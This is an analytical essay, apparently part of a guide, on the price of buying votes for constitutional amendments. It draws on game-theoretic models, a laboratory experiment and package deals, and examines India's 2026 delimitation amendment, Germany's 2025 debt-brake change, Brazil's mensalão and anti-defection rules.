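Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012), in *Sequential legislative lobbying*, calculate the factors for two ways of amending the Canadian constitution, treating each province as one voter. A 1971 plan required the consent of Ontario and Quebec, two of the four Atlantic provinces, and either British Columbia and at least one prairie province or all three prairie provinces. The three groups add 2, 4/3 and 5/3, for a factor of 5. The rule Canada adopted in 1982 requires seven of the ten provinces that together have at least half the population, and has a factor of 3.

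Ontario and Quebec account for half of the difference. Each could have vetoed an amendment under the earlier plan, so the buyer would have had to pay each of them the full W, whereas under the 1982 rule W is enough for the two together. Their vetoes would also have made blocking cheap, because a blocker who offered first would only have had to match what the amendment was worth to the other side. Le Breton and colleagues find the same pattern in the United Nations Security Council, where the five permanent members account for 5 of the factor of 6.43. The paper doesn't claim that lobbies buy votes in either body.

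A chamber can also change its own hurdle through its internal rules. Myerson and Diermeier show that a second chamber or a presidential veto can encourage a chamber to adopt supermajority rules or give some of its members a veto, while a single chamber has reason to delegate power to a leader. The reason may be how much a higher factor adds to the buyer's total. If the other chamber's factor is already 3, a chamber that raises its own from 1 to 2 doubles what its members receive but raises the buyer's total only from 4W to 5W. A single chamber that did the same would double the buyer's total, and more buyers would give up. An assessor should therefore calculate the factor from both the text of the constitution and the way the chamber actually decides, including any committee or leader who can stop a measure.

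Adding up hurdles may overstate the protection a second chamber gives when the resistance comes from voters rather than a rival with money. *Government corruption and legislative procedures* compares legislatures with one and two chambers, where lobbies offer legislators money and citizens offer them votes. Two chambers make legislators more accountable if the same party controls both, but not necessarily if opposing parties do.

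### If neither side has the last word

All these figures assume that the rival moves last. Groseclose and Snyder argue that a proposal's sponsors must build their coalition first because they have to beat the status quo, and that opponents can attack again whenever the coalition has to last through several sessions. The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman object that nothing stops opponents from approaching legislators at the same time as the sponsors. Groseclose and Snyder's argument seems stronger for constitutional amendments than for ordinary laws, because an amendment often has to pass several votes and sometimes state ratification, which gives opponents more chances to respond.

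In *Vote Buying II* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2006), neither lobbyist is guaranteed the final offer. The two take turns raising their offers until one declines to outbid the other. Neither can lower an offer already made, but a lobbyist who is outbid for a member can use that money elsewhere. Legislators again care only about how they vote.

If legislators' own preferences are small compared with the budgets, the side with the larger budget wins. To win a simple majority, the buyer then needs a budget slightly larger than W, rather than 1.98W. The loser foresees this and makes no offers, so the winner pays only what it takes to bring over enough members for a majority, which may be nothing. As with a leader who approaches members one at a time, the amount spent is a poor guide to the wealth that made the purchase possible.

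Where preferences do matter and budgets are tight, the winner is roughly the side with the larger sum of its budget and half the total value its supporters place on voting its way. In one example, three legislators decide between X, with a budget of 100, and Y, with 80. Two legislators lean very slightly towards X, and the third prefers Y by 30.5. Y begins by offering 55 to one of the first two and 25 to its own supporter. If X buys the cheapest vote, it spends 55 and frees the 55 that Y had promised. Y then offers 55 to the other legislator who leans towards X, and X cannot match it with the 45 it has left.

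X can win by buying Y's supporter instead, for 56. This costs one unit more but frees only 25 of Y's money, and X can match whatever Y does with that. The full cost of a vote is what the buyer pays plus what the rival gets back. The rival's payment therefore counts twice, because the buyer has to match it and the rival then gets it back. The legislator's preference counts only once, so it has half the weight of money in deciding who wins.

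Dekel and colleagues prove these results only for a simple majority, but they can be roughly extended to supermajorities if bidding pushes up every member's price together. In a house of 101 with a two-thirds rule, the buyer has to hold 68 votes at that price and the rival 34, so the buyer needs about twice the rival's budget. For three-quarters it needs about 2.9 times. On this reckoning, moving from a majority to a two-thirds rule doubles the budget a buyer needs, whereas it adds half when the rival replies last. The buyer still needs a smaller multiple of the rival's budget than in that case. An assessor who doesn't know how the bidding will go could use a range of twice W to three times W for two-thirds.

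The winner pays a different amount if the lobbyists make promises that are due only when their side wins, regardless of how each member voted. A project for a member's district is one example. Since the loser never has to pay, it can keep promising up to its limit. When neither side knows the other's limit, the winner promises about as much as the loser would have, adjusted for the members' own leanings, and all of it goes to members near the median. Visible spending should therefore be a better guide to W when a buyer offers benefits to constituencies than when it pays members directly.

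### A test in the laboratory

Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, ran the first laboratory test of Groseclose and Snyder's model. In their main experiment, 162 students in Zurich played the buyer and the rival, while a computer cast the votes of seven legislators, who each took the better offer. The measure needed four votes to pass. Winning was worth 300 to the buyer, who had 400 to spend. The rival had 200 to spend, and its gain from winning varied between rounds.

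The table compares predicted and observed behaviour when the buyer offered first and all seven legislators leaned equally against the measure. The lean is the amount the buyer would have had to pay each legislator if there were no rival. The predicted totals are slightly higher than the formula's because players could offer only whole numbers.

| Rival's gain from winning | Each legislator's lean | Members offered money: predicted, observed | Total offered: predicted, observed | Buyer won |
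|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 7, 5.6 | 25, 69 | 80% |
| 12 | 19.5 | 4, 4.9 | 128, 149 | 73% |
| 60 | 0.5 | 7, 6.3 | 109, 126 | 66% |
| 60 | 19.5 | 6, 3.8 | 238, 141 | 49% |
| 180 | 19.5 | 0, 0.7 | 0, 18 | 0% |

As the model predicts, the buyers formed oversized coalitions and bought more members when the legislators were nearly indifferent, but the exact numbers often differed from the predictions. The model predicted that the buyer would win every time in the first four rows. The worst failure was in the fourth row, where winning was possible but expensive and about a third of buyers offered nothing. Those who won there had about six votes on average, close to the prediction. Buyers' mistakes became smaller with practice.

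Most students also paid the members of their coalition equally, as the model recommends, but perhaps only because that was easiest. When three legislators favoured the measure and four opposed it, the best payments were unequal, and only about a third of winning buyers left every coalition member equally expensive for the rival to win back.

In other sessions both sides made their offers at the same time. Buyers won more often than when they went first, including 48 per cent of rounds in the last case in the table, where the model predicts that they never win against a rival who can reply. The predictions explained much less of the behaviour, accounting for 10 per cent of the variation in the number of members bought, compared with 42 per cent when the buyer went first. In a smaller game with three legislators, removing the rival's chance to reply should have cut the buyer's average spending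 from 5 to 2.25 when the legislators were nearly indifferent, but buyers offered about 6.6 either way.

The test doesn't directly show how thresholds affect the price, because a simple majority decided every vote. Students playing for about 50 Swiss francs may also behave differently from experienced whips or lobbyists. Overbidding by the rival does seem likely to carry over to real votes. In 36 per cent of the rounds that the rival won when it was predicted to lose, it had bid more than winning was worth to it. Fehrler and Schneider think some players wanted to win for its own sake. People who oppose a change to their constitution may well feel the same, so an assessor who estimates W from their financial interest alone will probably set the price too low.

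## Look for votes traded in package deals

The buyers considered so far offer something of their own in exchange for votes, but legislators can also trade votes with one another. In a logroll, members agree to support each other's bills. In a package deal, they combine the measures into a single vote or agreement so that nobody can collect a benefit and then break their promise.

Suppose three legislators, A, B and C, are considering two bills. Bill 1 would build a bridge in A's district and Bill 2 would build one in B's, and all three districts would share the costs. Each bill needs two votes, which is both a majority and two-thirds of three.

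| | Bill 1 | Bill 2 | Both bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| B | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| C | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| All three together | +1 | +1 | +2 |

If the members vote on each bill separately, both fail by two votes to one. If A and B trade votes, both pass. A and B each gain 3 and C loses 4, a net gain of 2 for the three together.

### Do vote trades make people better off?

Buchanan and Tullock defended vote trading partly because one vote per member takes no account of how much each member cares. In the table, a member who would gain 5 has the same say as one who would lose 2. By trading, A and B each give up their vote on a matter they care less about and win the one they care about most.

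If each bridge were worth 3 to its district instead of 5, however, A and B would still trade, because each would gain 1. C would still lose 4, so the three together would lose 2. Now suppose A and C also have a similar pair of bills, as do B and C. If all three pairs trade, all six bills pass. Each member gains 1 from each of its two trades and loses 4 from the trade between the other two, ending up 2 worse off than if nobody had traded.

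William Riker and Steven Brams described this trap in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973). A member can't escape it by refusing to trade. If A alone refuses, B and C still trade with each other, and A loses 4 instead of 2.

Alessandra Casella and Thomas Palfrey prove in *Trading Votes for Votes* (2019) that members who trade this way can always reach a stable allocation of votes, one that no group able to trade wants to change, in a finite number of trades. If any group may trade, including the whole house, the outcome is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would be better for everyone. That rules out the result with six bills, because all three members would agree to undo it. If only pairs can trade, that result stands, because two members who cancelled their trade would each lose 3 and get back only 2.

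But a Pareto optimal outcome can still do more harm than good. If A and B gain 1 each and C loses 4, the outcome is Pareto optimal because any change would hurt A or B. Casella and Antonin Macé reviewed the theory and the experiments in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (2021) and concluded that trading votes, for other votes or for money, is typically inefficient. The results were more encouraging when voters could only move their own votes from one decision to another.

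Package deals also change who pays for the votes. In the earlier example of a house with 50 opponents, the 17 cheapest votes cost 153 in cash. A sponsor who controls the text could instead win those 17 members with a clause worth 17 to each, and leave taxpayers or the other 33 opponents to bear the cost. A governing party can do this much more easily than an outsider, so an estimate based on cash may greatly overstate what the party would have to spend.

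### How India's government gained 65 votes

India's government tried twice in 2026 to pass an amendment on delimitation, which means redrawing constituencies and dividing parliamentary seats among the states. The Lok Sabha voted 298 to 230 for the first version on 17 April, 54 votes short of the 352 needed. Jatin Anand of *The Indian Express* reported that 11 members were absent. The second version, the 132nd Amendment Bill, won by 363 to 166 on 1 December.

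Both versions combined a larger Lok Sabha with the quota for women. They differed mainly in how the states would share the new seats. As Hindustan Times' *Law & politics* (2026) explains, the April bill would have returned to sharing them by population, and southern states feared losing influence to northern states whose populations had grown faster. The December bill specified the 50 per cent increase for every state and froze the states' shares until 2051.

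The table shows where the 65 extra votes came from. The first five figures are from *The Indian Express*, as Outlook India reported them, and the last is from the official voting data in Hindustan Times' *At least 9 MPs cross-vote on delimitation bill; RJD, AAP seek disqualification*.

| Source of the extra votes | Votes | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| DMK, from Tamil Nadu | 22 | The party supported the revised text |
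| NCP (SP), from Maharashtra | 7 | The party supported the revised text, but an eighth member voted no |
| Former Trinamool Congress members, from West Bengal | 20 | They left their party in June and joined a government ally |
| Former Shiv Sena (UBT) members, from Maharashtra | 6 | They moved to a rival Shiv Sena allied with the government |
| Shiromani Akali Dal, from Punjab | 1 | The party's only member voted yes |
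| Other opposition members and independents | 9 | They voted yes individually, by the official record |

The total is net of small changes, such as the death of a governing-party member on the morning of the December vote. Accounts also differ on individual votes. ABP Live's *स्टालिन-पवार का साथ भी नहीं आया काम*, for instance, counts a tenth, Umesh Patel, among the independents who helped the government.

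The 26 members who changed parties did so before the government published the revised text. While observers still thought the DMK might simply stay away from a vote on delimitation, Zee News' *Modi govt nears two-thirds mark in Parliament* put the governing alliance at 319 seats, up from 293 after the 2024 election. The new guarantee on seats therefore can't explain those 26 votes, and at most explains the 29 from the DMK and the NCP (SP).

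The bill would still have passed if ten members had voted no instead of yes, but not if eleven had. The table below applies that limit to each group.

| If this group had voted no | Result | Would the bill have passed? |
|---|---|---|
| DMK (22) | 341 to 188 | No |
| Former Trinamool Congress members (20) | 343 to 186 | No |
| Nine individual cross-voters | 354 to 175 | Yes |
| NCP (SP) (7) | 356 to 173 | Yes |
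| Former Shiv Sena (UBT) members (6) | 357 to 172 | Yes |

The individual cross-voters drew most of the attention afterwards, but the government could have done without them. The bill would have failed if the DMK's 22 members had voted against it, though it would still have passed by 341 to 166 if they had all stayed away.

The government didn't know the final numbers beforehand. Onmanorama's *Defections, cross-voting and absentees helped the Centre push Delimitation Bill* (2026) calculates that it could expect 354 votes from its allies and the parties that had announced support. If all 537 eligible members had voted, it would have needed 358. It therefore needed four more votes or six absences, and it got nine unexpected votes and seven absences. An investigator should start from the shortfall the sponsors faced before the vote, because that would have given them a motive to offer something.

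### What the package offered

The guarantee on seats was probably worth more to the DMK than a comparison with the existing Lok Sabha suggests. According to unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *BJP’s months-long operation to flip Opposition MPs pays off*, negotiators for the governing BJP reminded the DMK that the freeze on states' shares of seats was due to expire. If a new division followed the latest census, the south would lose seats. A legislator's reserve price depends on what will happen if the measure fails, so a sponsor can offer less when that outcome is getting worse for the legislator.

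The guarantee may not have been decisive even for the DMK. The same report says that supporting the bill became easier for the party after the state elections, when its old ally, the Congress party, deserted it and helped a rival form the government of Tamil Nadu. Some DMK leaders still opposed the deal. An assessor can see that a concession came before a vote, but not how much the concession influenced it.

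Odisha's 32 seats were a smaller concession than they sound. The state has 21, and a 50 per cent increase would give it 31.5. The home minister, Amit Shah, told the Lok Sabha that this would be rounded up to 32, according to The Asian Age's *Lok Sabha Passes Constitution Amendment, Delimitation Bills by 363–166 Amid Cross-Voting* (2026). If the same rule applies everywhere, every state with an odd number of seats gains half a seat, so Odisha received no special treatment. The Biju Janata Dal, the Odisha party that then announced its support, was one of four regional parties with 20 Rajya Sabha votes between them, by the count in Mohan's *Delimitation vote likely to hit Congress-led INDIA bloc dynamics*. If all 20 had gone the other way, the result there would have been 157 to 85 instead of 177 to 65, and the bill would have failed, although no single party's votes were decisive.

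The 50 per cent increase also benefits legislators themselves. If the Lok Sabha stayed at its present size, a one-third quota for women would close a third of the existing seats to men. If it grew by half, two-thirds of the new total would equal the old total, so the number of seats open to men would stay the same. The government argued that a larger house would make room for the quota without reducing the number of existing seats. The same was true under the April bill's ceiling, so this doesn't explain the change in the vote, but it may explain why the sponsors joined the two measures.

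State legislators, who have to ratify the amendment, would gain in the same way, because the bill increases the size of their assemblies by 50 per cent. It also raises the limit on an assembly's size from 500 to 650, which lets Uttar Pradesh, with 403 seats, expand without being split into smaller states.

Ratification had hardly begun by 4 December 2026. At least 14 of the 28 state legislatures must approve the bill. Chhattisgarh's assembly was to be one of the first to consider it, in a special session on 7–8 December (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Chhattisgarh to convene special Assembly session on December 7-8*). Gujarat's assembly was due to consider it on 10 December. Gujarat would go from 26 to 39 seats in the Lok Sabha and from 182 to 273 in its own assembly, according to *Gujarat eyes first-mover advantage* (Kshatriya, 2026). The BJP governs both states.

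### Allegations of money and threats

Several opposition politicians alleged that the government had also used money and threats. Rohit Pawar, a state legislator from the NCP (SP), said that three of his party's members of Parliament had each been offered 90 to 130 crore rupees (a crore is ten million). The New Indian Express (2026) reported that Rahul Gandhi, the Leader of the Opposition, spoke of "thousands of crores". The BJP denied the charges of vote buying, and none of the allegations has been proved.

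Pratima Mondal, a Trinamool Congress member, told the house that a state legislator and two policemen had come to her home in Delhi to ask her to abstain. A party colleague accused Kirti Azad of voting yes because someone had promised to withdraw legal cases against him, but Azad called his vote a considered decision. The Samajwadi Party claimed a judge was holding one of its absent members captive in Ghaziabad, but the city's police denied that anyone had stopped an elected representative there.

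Even the list of cross-voters is in dispute. The voting machines first showed 277 to 136, and paper slips brought the result to 363 to 166, according to Republic World's *5 Opposition MPs From RJD, AAP, TMC Cross-Voted* (2026). Members use slips when the machine misses their vote or records it wrongly, and the published record names only members who used slips. Four of the nine cross-voters it lists deny voting yes. If all four voted no, the bill would still have passed by 359 to 170.

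The alleged 90 to 130 crore comes from one politician's account of offers made to other people, so an investigator can't treat it as the price of a vote. The purpose of any such offer is also unclear, because the party's leadership publicly backed the bill and seven of its eight members voted for it. The individual cross-voters are better subjects for investigation, since India's law on defection lets their parties ask for their disqualification, and a member who runs that risk probably has a strong reason.

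### Two comparisons: Germany in 2025 and the United States in 1865

Germany's constitutional amendment of March 2025 was a package deal with published terms. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, who were about to form a government, wanted to relax the debt brake, the constitutional limit on public borrowing. They had 403 seats in the outgoing Bundestag and needed 489 votes, two-thirds of its 733 members. They also had to act quickly, because the newly elected Bundestag would meet a week after the vote, and two parties opposed to the plan would hold 216 of its 630 seats, enough to block any amendment.

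The Greens, with 117 seats, could therefore ask for a lot. They secured 100 billion euros of the planned 500 billion euro infrastructure fund for the federal climate fund. They also won a condition that the money be additional to normal investment, a reference to climate neutrality by 2045, and a wider definition of the security spending exempt from the debt brake. The Bundestag passed the amendment by 512 to 206 on 18 March.

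The second chamber, the Bundesrat, represents the state governments. The package also gave the states 100 billion euros from the fund and permission to borrow up to 0.35 per cent of national output a year. The Bundesrat approved the amendment three days later with 53 of its 69 votes, seven more than necessary.

The Greens' gains went to a policy their voters support, and anyone could read the terms before the vote. That makes the deal easier to judge than the Indian one, where several causes were at work. Even so, many of the taxpayers who will repay the borrowing were too young to vote for any of the parties that made the deal.

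The sponsors of the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States, also had to try twice. In June 1864 the House of Representatives voted 93 to 65 for it, 13 votes short of two-thirds. On 31 January 1865 the House passed it by 119 to 56. Eight members did not vote, all of them Democrats, whose party mostly opposed the amendment. If four of them had voted no, the amendment would have failed, because 60 votes against would have required 120 in favour.

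President Lincoln and his secretary of state, William Seward, lobbied hard for the change. The lobbyists' letters mention money, but historians have found no proof that it bought a vote. Government appointments are easier to trace. For example, George Yeaman of Kentucky voted yes and became the American minister to Denmark later that year, though this doesn't prove that he traded his vote for the post.

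At least one person proposed a logroll. Lincoln's secretary John Nicolay wrote in January 1865 that James Ashley, who was leading the campaign for the amendment in the House, had come to the president about a senator's bill to end a railway's monopoly in New Jersey. Ashley believed that if the Senate put the bill off, the railway would get New Jersey's Democrats to help the amendment by voting for it or being absent. Lincoln replied that he could do nothing with the senator. Two of the eight absentees were New Jersey Democrats, which would justify investigating further but isn't enough to conclude that there was a deal.

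### Would each part pass alone?

An assessor can test a package by asking how the house would have voted on each part separately. Evidence includes earlier votes, party statements from before the parts were joined, and failed attempts to separate them. If every part would have passed alone, the package only saved time. If a popular part carried an unpopular one, the unpopular part is a rider, and the size of the majority is weak evidence of support for it. If no part would have passed alone, the package is a logroll like the one between A and B, and the assessor should work out who was in C's position.

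The defence part of the German package would probably have passed alone, because the Greens were willing to exempt defence spending from the debt brake without the rest. The infrastructure fund needed their votes, and they supported it only on their own terms.

India's Parliament passed the women's quota on its own in 2023 with almost no opposition, but that law postponed the quota until a delimitation based on a future census. The 2026 bill would have brought the quota forward by allowing the use of an older census. Hindustan Times' *Delimitation bill LIVE* (2026) reports the Congress party's complaint that the government was using the quota to push through the increase in seats. The package failed in the April vote without the guarantee to the states, which shows that the quota alone wasn't enough to get the increase passed.

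Nobody knows whether the increase in seats would have passed without the quota. In December the Lok Sabha voted on the main clauses together, and the government won by 361 to 168, so there is no record of support for each clause. Separate votes might not have settled the question, because some male members may support a quota only if the house grows. The test works best when members can judge each part independently.

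The test also can't separate a concession from the provision it changes. The guarantee to the states is part of the rule for sharing seats, so it makes little sense to ask whether it would pass alone. For a concession like this, it is better to ask whether the measure would have passed without it. If the DMK and the NCP (SP) had voted no, as they did in April, the December bill would have failed with 334 votes for and 195 against, even with all the members who had changed parties.

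### Single-subject rules

Some constitutions try to prevent packages by limiting each bill or amendment to one subject. Most American states have such a rule for ordinary laws, though the United States Congress does not. Switzerland's constitution applies the rule to its own partial revisions. Oregon requires a separate vote on each amendment, and in 1998 its supreme court struck down an amendment on the rights of crime victims because it combined several changes in one vote.

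Deciding what counts as a subject is difficult. India's sponsors could describe the quota, the extra seats and the states' shares as one subject, the composition of the legislatures. Germany's could say that their whole package concerned public borrowing. A court that defines subjects broadly will stop almost nothing, while one that defines them narrowly has a great deal of discretion. John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen found in *Aggressive Enforcement of the Single Subject Rule* (2010) that judges in states with strict enforcement upheld 83 per cent of challenged citizens' initiatives when they were likely to favour the policy, and 42 per cent when they were likely to oppose it. The difference was much smaller where courts applied the rule with restraint.

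A strict rule can also prevent trades that do more good than harm, such as the one in the first table. Michael Gilbert's *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (2006) argues that courts should use these rules against riders but allow logrolls, because a logroll can benefit a majority while a rider usually doesn't.

A drafter wary of giving judges so much power could let a fixed share of the members, perhaps a fifth, demand a separate vote on any part of an amendment that could take effect by itself. Members would then have to cast a recorded vote on each part. They could still promise to vote for one another's parts, but sponsors could no longer count on a single vote to carry the whole package, and observers could see which members had voted against their known positions. Neither this rule nor a single-subject rule would affect a trade between an amendment and an unrelated bill,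 such as the trade Ashley took to Lincoln.

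## Find out who sells: individual members or party leaders

The DMK's leadership delivered 22 votes for India's amendment in December 2026, while nine other members crossed over one at a time. An assessor needs to know whether to expect sales by party leaders or by individual members, because the two have different prices and leave different evidence.

A cohesive party, whose members nearly always vote together, can make it harder to buy individual members' votes. Its leaders notice anyone who breaks ranks and can expel that member or refuse to nominate them at the next election. In some countries, they can also ask for the member's seat to be declared vacant. But if members follow instructions, a buyer who wins over the leader gets all their votes in one deal.

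### Twenty purchases or one

Suppose a party has 20 members who dislike an amendment, with reserve prices of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. Their leader also dislikes it and has a reserve price of 40, which would cover the damage to the party's name and the risk of losing the leadership.

A member who disobeys the leader faces a fixed penalty. If the leader opposes the amendment, the buyer has to pay each member enough to cover both that penalty and the member's reserve price. If the leader sells, members face the penalty for voting no. Those whose reserve price is no higher than the penalty vote yes unpaid, and the buyer pays the others only the difference between their reserve price and the penalty. The table also assumes a 2 per cent chance that each person who receives an offer will report it.

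| Penalty for disobedience | Price of 20 separate purchases | Price of buying through the leader | Chance of exposure, separate purchases | Chance of exposure, through the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 250 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 310 | 160 | 33% | 28% |
| 10 | 410 | 95 | 33% | 20% |
| 20 | 610 | 40 | 33% | 2% |

A leader who cannot punish members has nothing to sell, so the buyer goes straight to the members. As discipline gets stronger, buying members separately costs more and buying the leader's bloc costs less. At a penalty of 10, buying from the leader is cheaper unless the leader's own reserve price is above 355. The leader could charge far more than 40 if the buyer had no other party to turn to.

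Party discipline therefore protects a constitution only to the extent that the leader resists being bought. If a party's members never rebel, an assessor should focus mainly on estimating the leader's reserve price, including what the leader would lose if party members or voters found out.

### Leaders as hurdles and as brokers

The same thing happens when a rival can bid. In a house of 99 independent members with a two-thirds rule, a buyer needs about 2.9 times W, the most the rival would spend. If three leaders each control 33 votes, the buyer needs only two of them, and the formula gives 1.5W. A leader who can block the measure but can't deliver votes, such as a presiding officer who controls the agenda, adds a hurdle and raises the price from 2.9W to 3.9W.

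A party can also buy another party's votes and resell them. *Power Brokers* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2015) models three parties that meet in pairs at random. At each meeting, one may offer to buy the other's voting rights or to sell its own. A party that sells drops out of the bargaining and votes as the buyer instructs. Once a party holds a majority, it can enact its favourite policy or keep bargaining.

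In one version, A has a majority from the start, and C can't pay enough to make up for what A would lose under C's policy. Without B, A would therefore keep its votes and enact its own policy. But if B also prefers C's policy to A's, B and C together may be able to pay enough. If they can, A sells its votes to B, B sells them to C, and C enacts its policy.

According to these results, the broker must want the policy that passes, because A would not sell to a party that might keep the votes for its own purposes, and because the broker has to put in some of the money. On average the broker pays out more than it receives, so an investigator who looks for a middleman's commission could miss a broker whose reward was the policy itself.

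Iaryczower and Oliveros add that an interest group with no votes of its own could do the same job if it had access to the negotiations. Their real-world example is the 1991 privatisation of Argentina's national oil and gas company, when Néstor Kirchner, governor of Santa Cruz and later president, brokered the support of the oil-producing provinces in the Senate.

These deals can be bad even for the parties involved. In one numerical example, the three parties gain a combined 525, though B's favourite policy would have given them 1,010. The model assumes simple majority voting and binding sales, so it shows that such brokers can exist, but not how common they are.

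### Brazil's monthly payments

In June 2005 Roberto Jefferson, the president of Brazil's PTB party, told the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* that the governing Workers' Party had been paying deputies from other allied parties 30,000 reais a month. Brazilians called the scheme the *mensalão*, or "big monthly payment". Investigators traced about 55 million reais through the firms of an advertising executive, Marcos Valério. Jefferson said he had received 4 million of a promised 20 million reais for his own party.

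The Supreme Federal Court convicted 25 of 37 defendants in 2012, including José Dirceu, who had been President Lula's chief of staff. The defence argued that the money was undeclared campaign funding, but most of the judges held that it had bought support in Congress. In 2014 the court overturned Dirceu's conspiracy conviction but left his bribery conviction in place.

Seven of those convicted were deputies from allied parties who had taken money for their support. Five of the seven had led their party or its group in the lower house, which suggests that the government mainly bought support in bulk from leaders, although the popular image is of each deputy receiving a monthly wage.

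The distinction mattered when opponents asked the court to annul a constitutional amendment on pensions. The lower house had passed it in 2003 with about 50 more votes than the 308 it needed. In 2020 the court accepted that bought votes could invalidate an amendment, but refused to annul this one because seven votes could not have changed the result.

Counting convicted sellers makes sense if each sold only his own vote. If leaders sold blocs, many more votes could be affected, since the three main parties in the scheme had elected about 100 deputies in 2002. Proving this would take evidence of what each leader promised and how many members followed. Dozens of opposition deputies also voted for the reform, so some of the support was probably genuine.

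When a buyer deals with party leaders, fewer people know about the payments, but each of them knows more. Jefferson could describe the whole arrangement when he went public after a bribery scandal in the postal service began to threaten him.

### How India's law makes members sell in groups

*Two-Thirds* (Bhuyan, 2026) cites an estimate that almost half of the 4,000 legislators elected in India in 1967 and 1971 later changed sides. Parliament responded in 1985 by adding the Tenth Schedule to the constitution. Under it, members can lose their seats for leaving their party, or for voting or abstaining against its instructions without permission, unless the party condones the act within 15 days. The presiding officer of each house decides these cases.

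India's anti-defection law originally protected any group of at least a third of a party's members in a house if the party had split. Parliament abolished that exception in 2003 because legislators had abused it, as Business Standard's *TMC, Shiv Sena breakaway put focus back on anti-defection law, mergers* explains. The law still protects members whose party merges with another if at least two-thirds of the party's members in the house agree, according to the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs.

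Legislators have used this clause to leave without their party. In 2019, 10 of the 15 Congress members of Goa's assembly joined the BJP. The two parties did not merge, but the Bombay High Court ruled in 2022 that the agreement of two-thirds of the legislators was enough. In another case in 2023, the Supreme Court distinguished a party from its legislators, but an appeal in the Goa case was still pending when three groups used the same argument in 2026. The numbers come from Hindustan Times' *What AAP, TMC and Uddhav's Sena have in common*.

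| Party and house | Members before | Members who left | Fewest needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), upper house | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Trinamool Congress, lower house | 28 | 20 | 19 |
| Shiv Sena (UBT), lower house | 9 | 6 | 6 |

In two of the three groups, if one member had backed out, the rest would have lost their claim to protection, so each member could have held out for a high price. The clause also sets the minimum number of members who can sell their votes together without risking their seats. To get one vote from a party of nine, a buyer has to bring over six members or find one who will risk losing their seat.

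Group sales seem to have replaced individual sales in India's national Parliament. Mint's *The story of India's post-election defection wave since 2022, in charts* (2026) reports that the Association for Democratic Reforms, a watchdog, counted 33 members who switched parties between 2022 and July 2026. All 33 used the merger clause in the anti-defection law, and every switch benefited the governing alliance. At state level, six Congress members in Gujarat and Himachal Pradesh got round the law another way, by resigning or losing their seats and then winning by-elections for the BJP.

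The Trinamool rebels said they had merged with the Nationalist Citizens Party of India, which had no elected seat at any level. A BJP member of Parliament involved in the discussions told the Hindustan Times (*Anti-defection law*) why the rebels had chosen that party, so the BJP, which benefited, took part in the planning. That isn't evidence of payment, because Trinamool had just lost power in West Bengal and politicians often leave a losing party without being bribed.

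Slow decisions weaken the law further. When the upper house voted on the amendment on 3 December, AAP's petition against its seven former members had been pending since 26 April. The Supreme Court refused that day to stop them from voting and told AAP to raise the matter in the house, according to Free Press Journal's *Cross-Voting Ripples Continue Amid Opposition Days After LS Passed Delimitation Bill*. The presiding officer may also belong to the side that gained the defectors. In Telangana, a speaker appointed by Congress rejected petitions against legislators who had joined Congress, though the courts later disqualified one of them.

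Quick decisions might not have stopped the amendment, however. Under a rule that counts only those voting, the opposition still loses an unseated defector's vote, as if that member had abstained. If the Speaker had unseated all 26 lower-house members who had changed parties, the December vote would have been 337 to 166, still more than two-thirds. Only by-elections that returned opponents of the bill could have restored the lost votes against it.

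### Malaysia's rule without a group exception

Malaysia amended its constitution in 2022, two years after defections brought down a government. Members of the lower house who resign from the party they were elected to represent now lose their seats, as do independents who join a party. The rule has no exception for groups, so under it India's 20 Trinamool rebels could not have kept their seats by joining another party together.

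But the Malaysian rule depends on party membership, not on how members vote. Six MPs from Bersatu, an opposition party, declared their support for Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim without resigning from the party. Bersatu changed its constitution so that they would cease to be members, but in July 2024 the Speaker ruled that they could keep their seats. A party's leaders can also move all its members from one coalition to another without putting any seat at risk. So a drafter who closes India's loophole may still leave leaders free to sell their members' votes as a block.

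### Evidence across countries

Two comparisons of electoral systems come close to testing whether strong leaders make politics more corrupt. Under closed-list proportional representation, party leaders decide the order in which candidates win seats. Under open lists, voters choose among a party's candidates, so members need money and popularity of their own.

Jana Kunicová and Susan Rose-Ackerman's *Electoral Rules and Constitutional Structures as Constraints on Corruption* (2005) compared up to 94 democracies and found the most corruption where closed lists were combined with a powerful president, which fits the view that party leaders sell votes in bulk. Eric Chang and Miriam Golden's *Electoral Systems, District Magnitude and Corruption* (2007) compared about 40 democracies and found that corruption rose with the number of members elected per district under open lists and fell with it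 under closed lists. Open-list systems were more corrupt than closed-list systems once districts elected more than about 15 members.

Both studies rely on perceptions of corruption in general. Neither measures how often party members vote together or what lobbyists pay for a vote, so they can't show which effect of cohesion is stronger. Countries also choose their electoral systems for reasons that may be connected with corruption.

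### Signs of each kind of sale

No single sign is conclusive, but several together can direct an investigation towards members or leaders.

| What to examine | Members selling separately | A leader selling the bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Who changed sides | A few members from several parties | Most of one party, including its whips |
| When they changed | After the party had given its instruction | The party changed its instruction first |
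| Where benefits went | A member's debts, court cases, relatives or district | Party funds, ministries or control of public bodies |
| What the party did next | It expelled them or asked for their seats | It did little, or promoted them |

In India, AAP's response to Malvinder Singh Kang fits the first column. Outlook India's *Delimitation Bill 2026* (2026) reports that he was the only one of the party's three lower-house members to vote yes, and that within two days the party had asked the Speaker to disqualify him.

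The Rashtriya Janata Dal (RJD), a party from Bihar, is harder to classify. The official record lists three of its four lower-house members as voting yes. ETV Bharat's *Lalu Yadav Seeks Clarification From Speaker Over 'Cross-Voting' By 3 MPs* (2026) identifies two of the three as the party's parliamentary leader and chief whip. All three at first denied voting yes, but one, Misa Bharti, later said they had supported the bill because they wanted seats reserved for women.

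A rival politician, Prashant Kishor, alleged that the party's working president, Tejashwi Yadav, had arranged the votes with the home minister in a deal involving money and court cases. Yadav rejected the allegation, which remains unproven. Alternatively, the parliamentary leaders may have acted without the party's head, or three members may simply have agreed with the bill.

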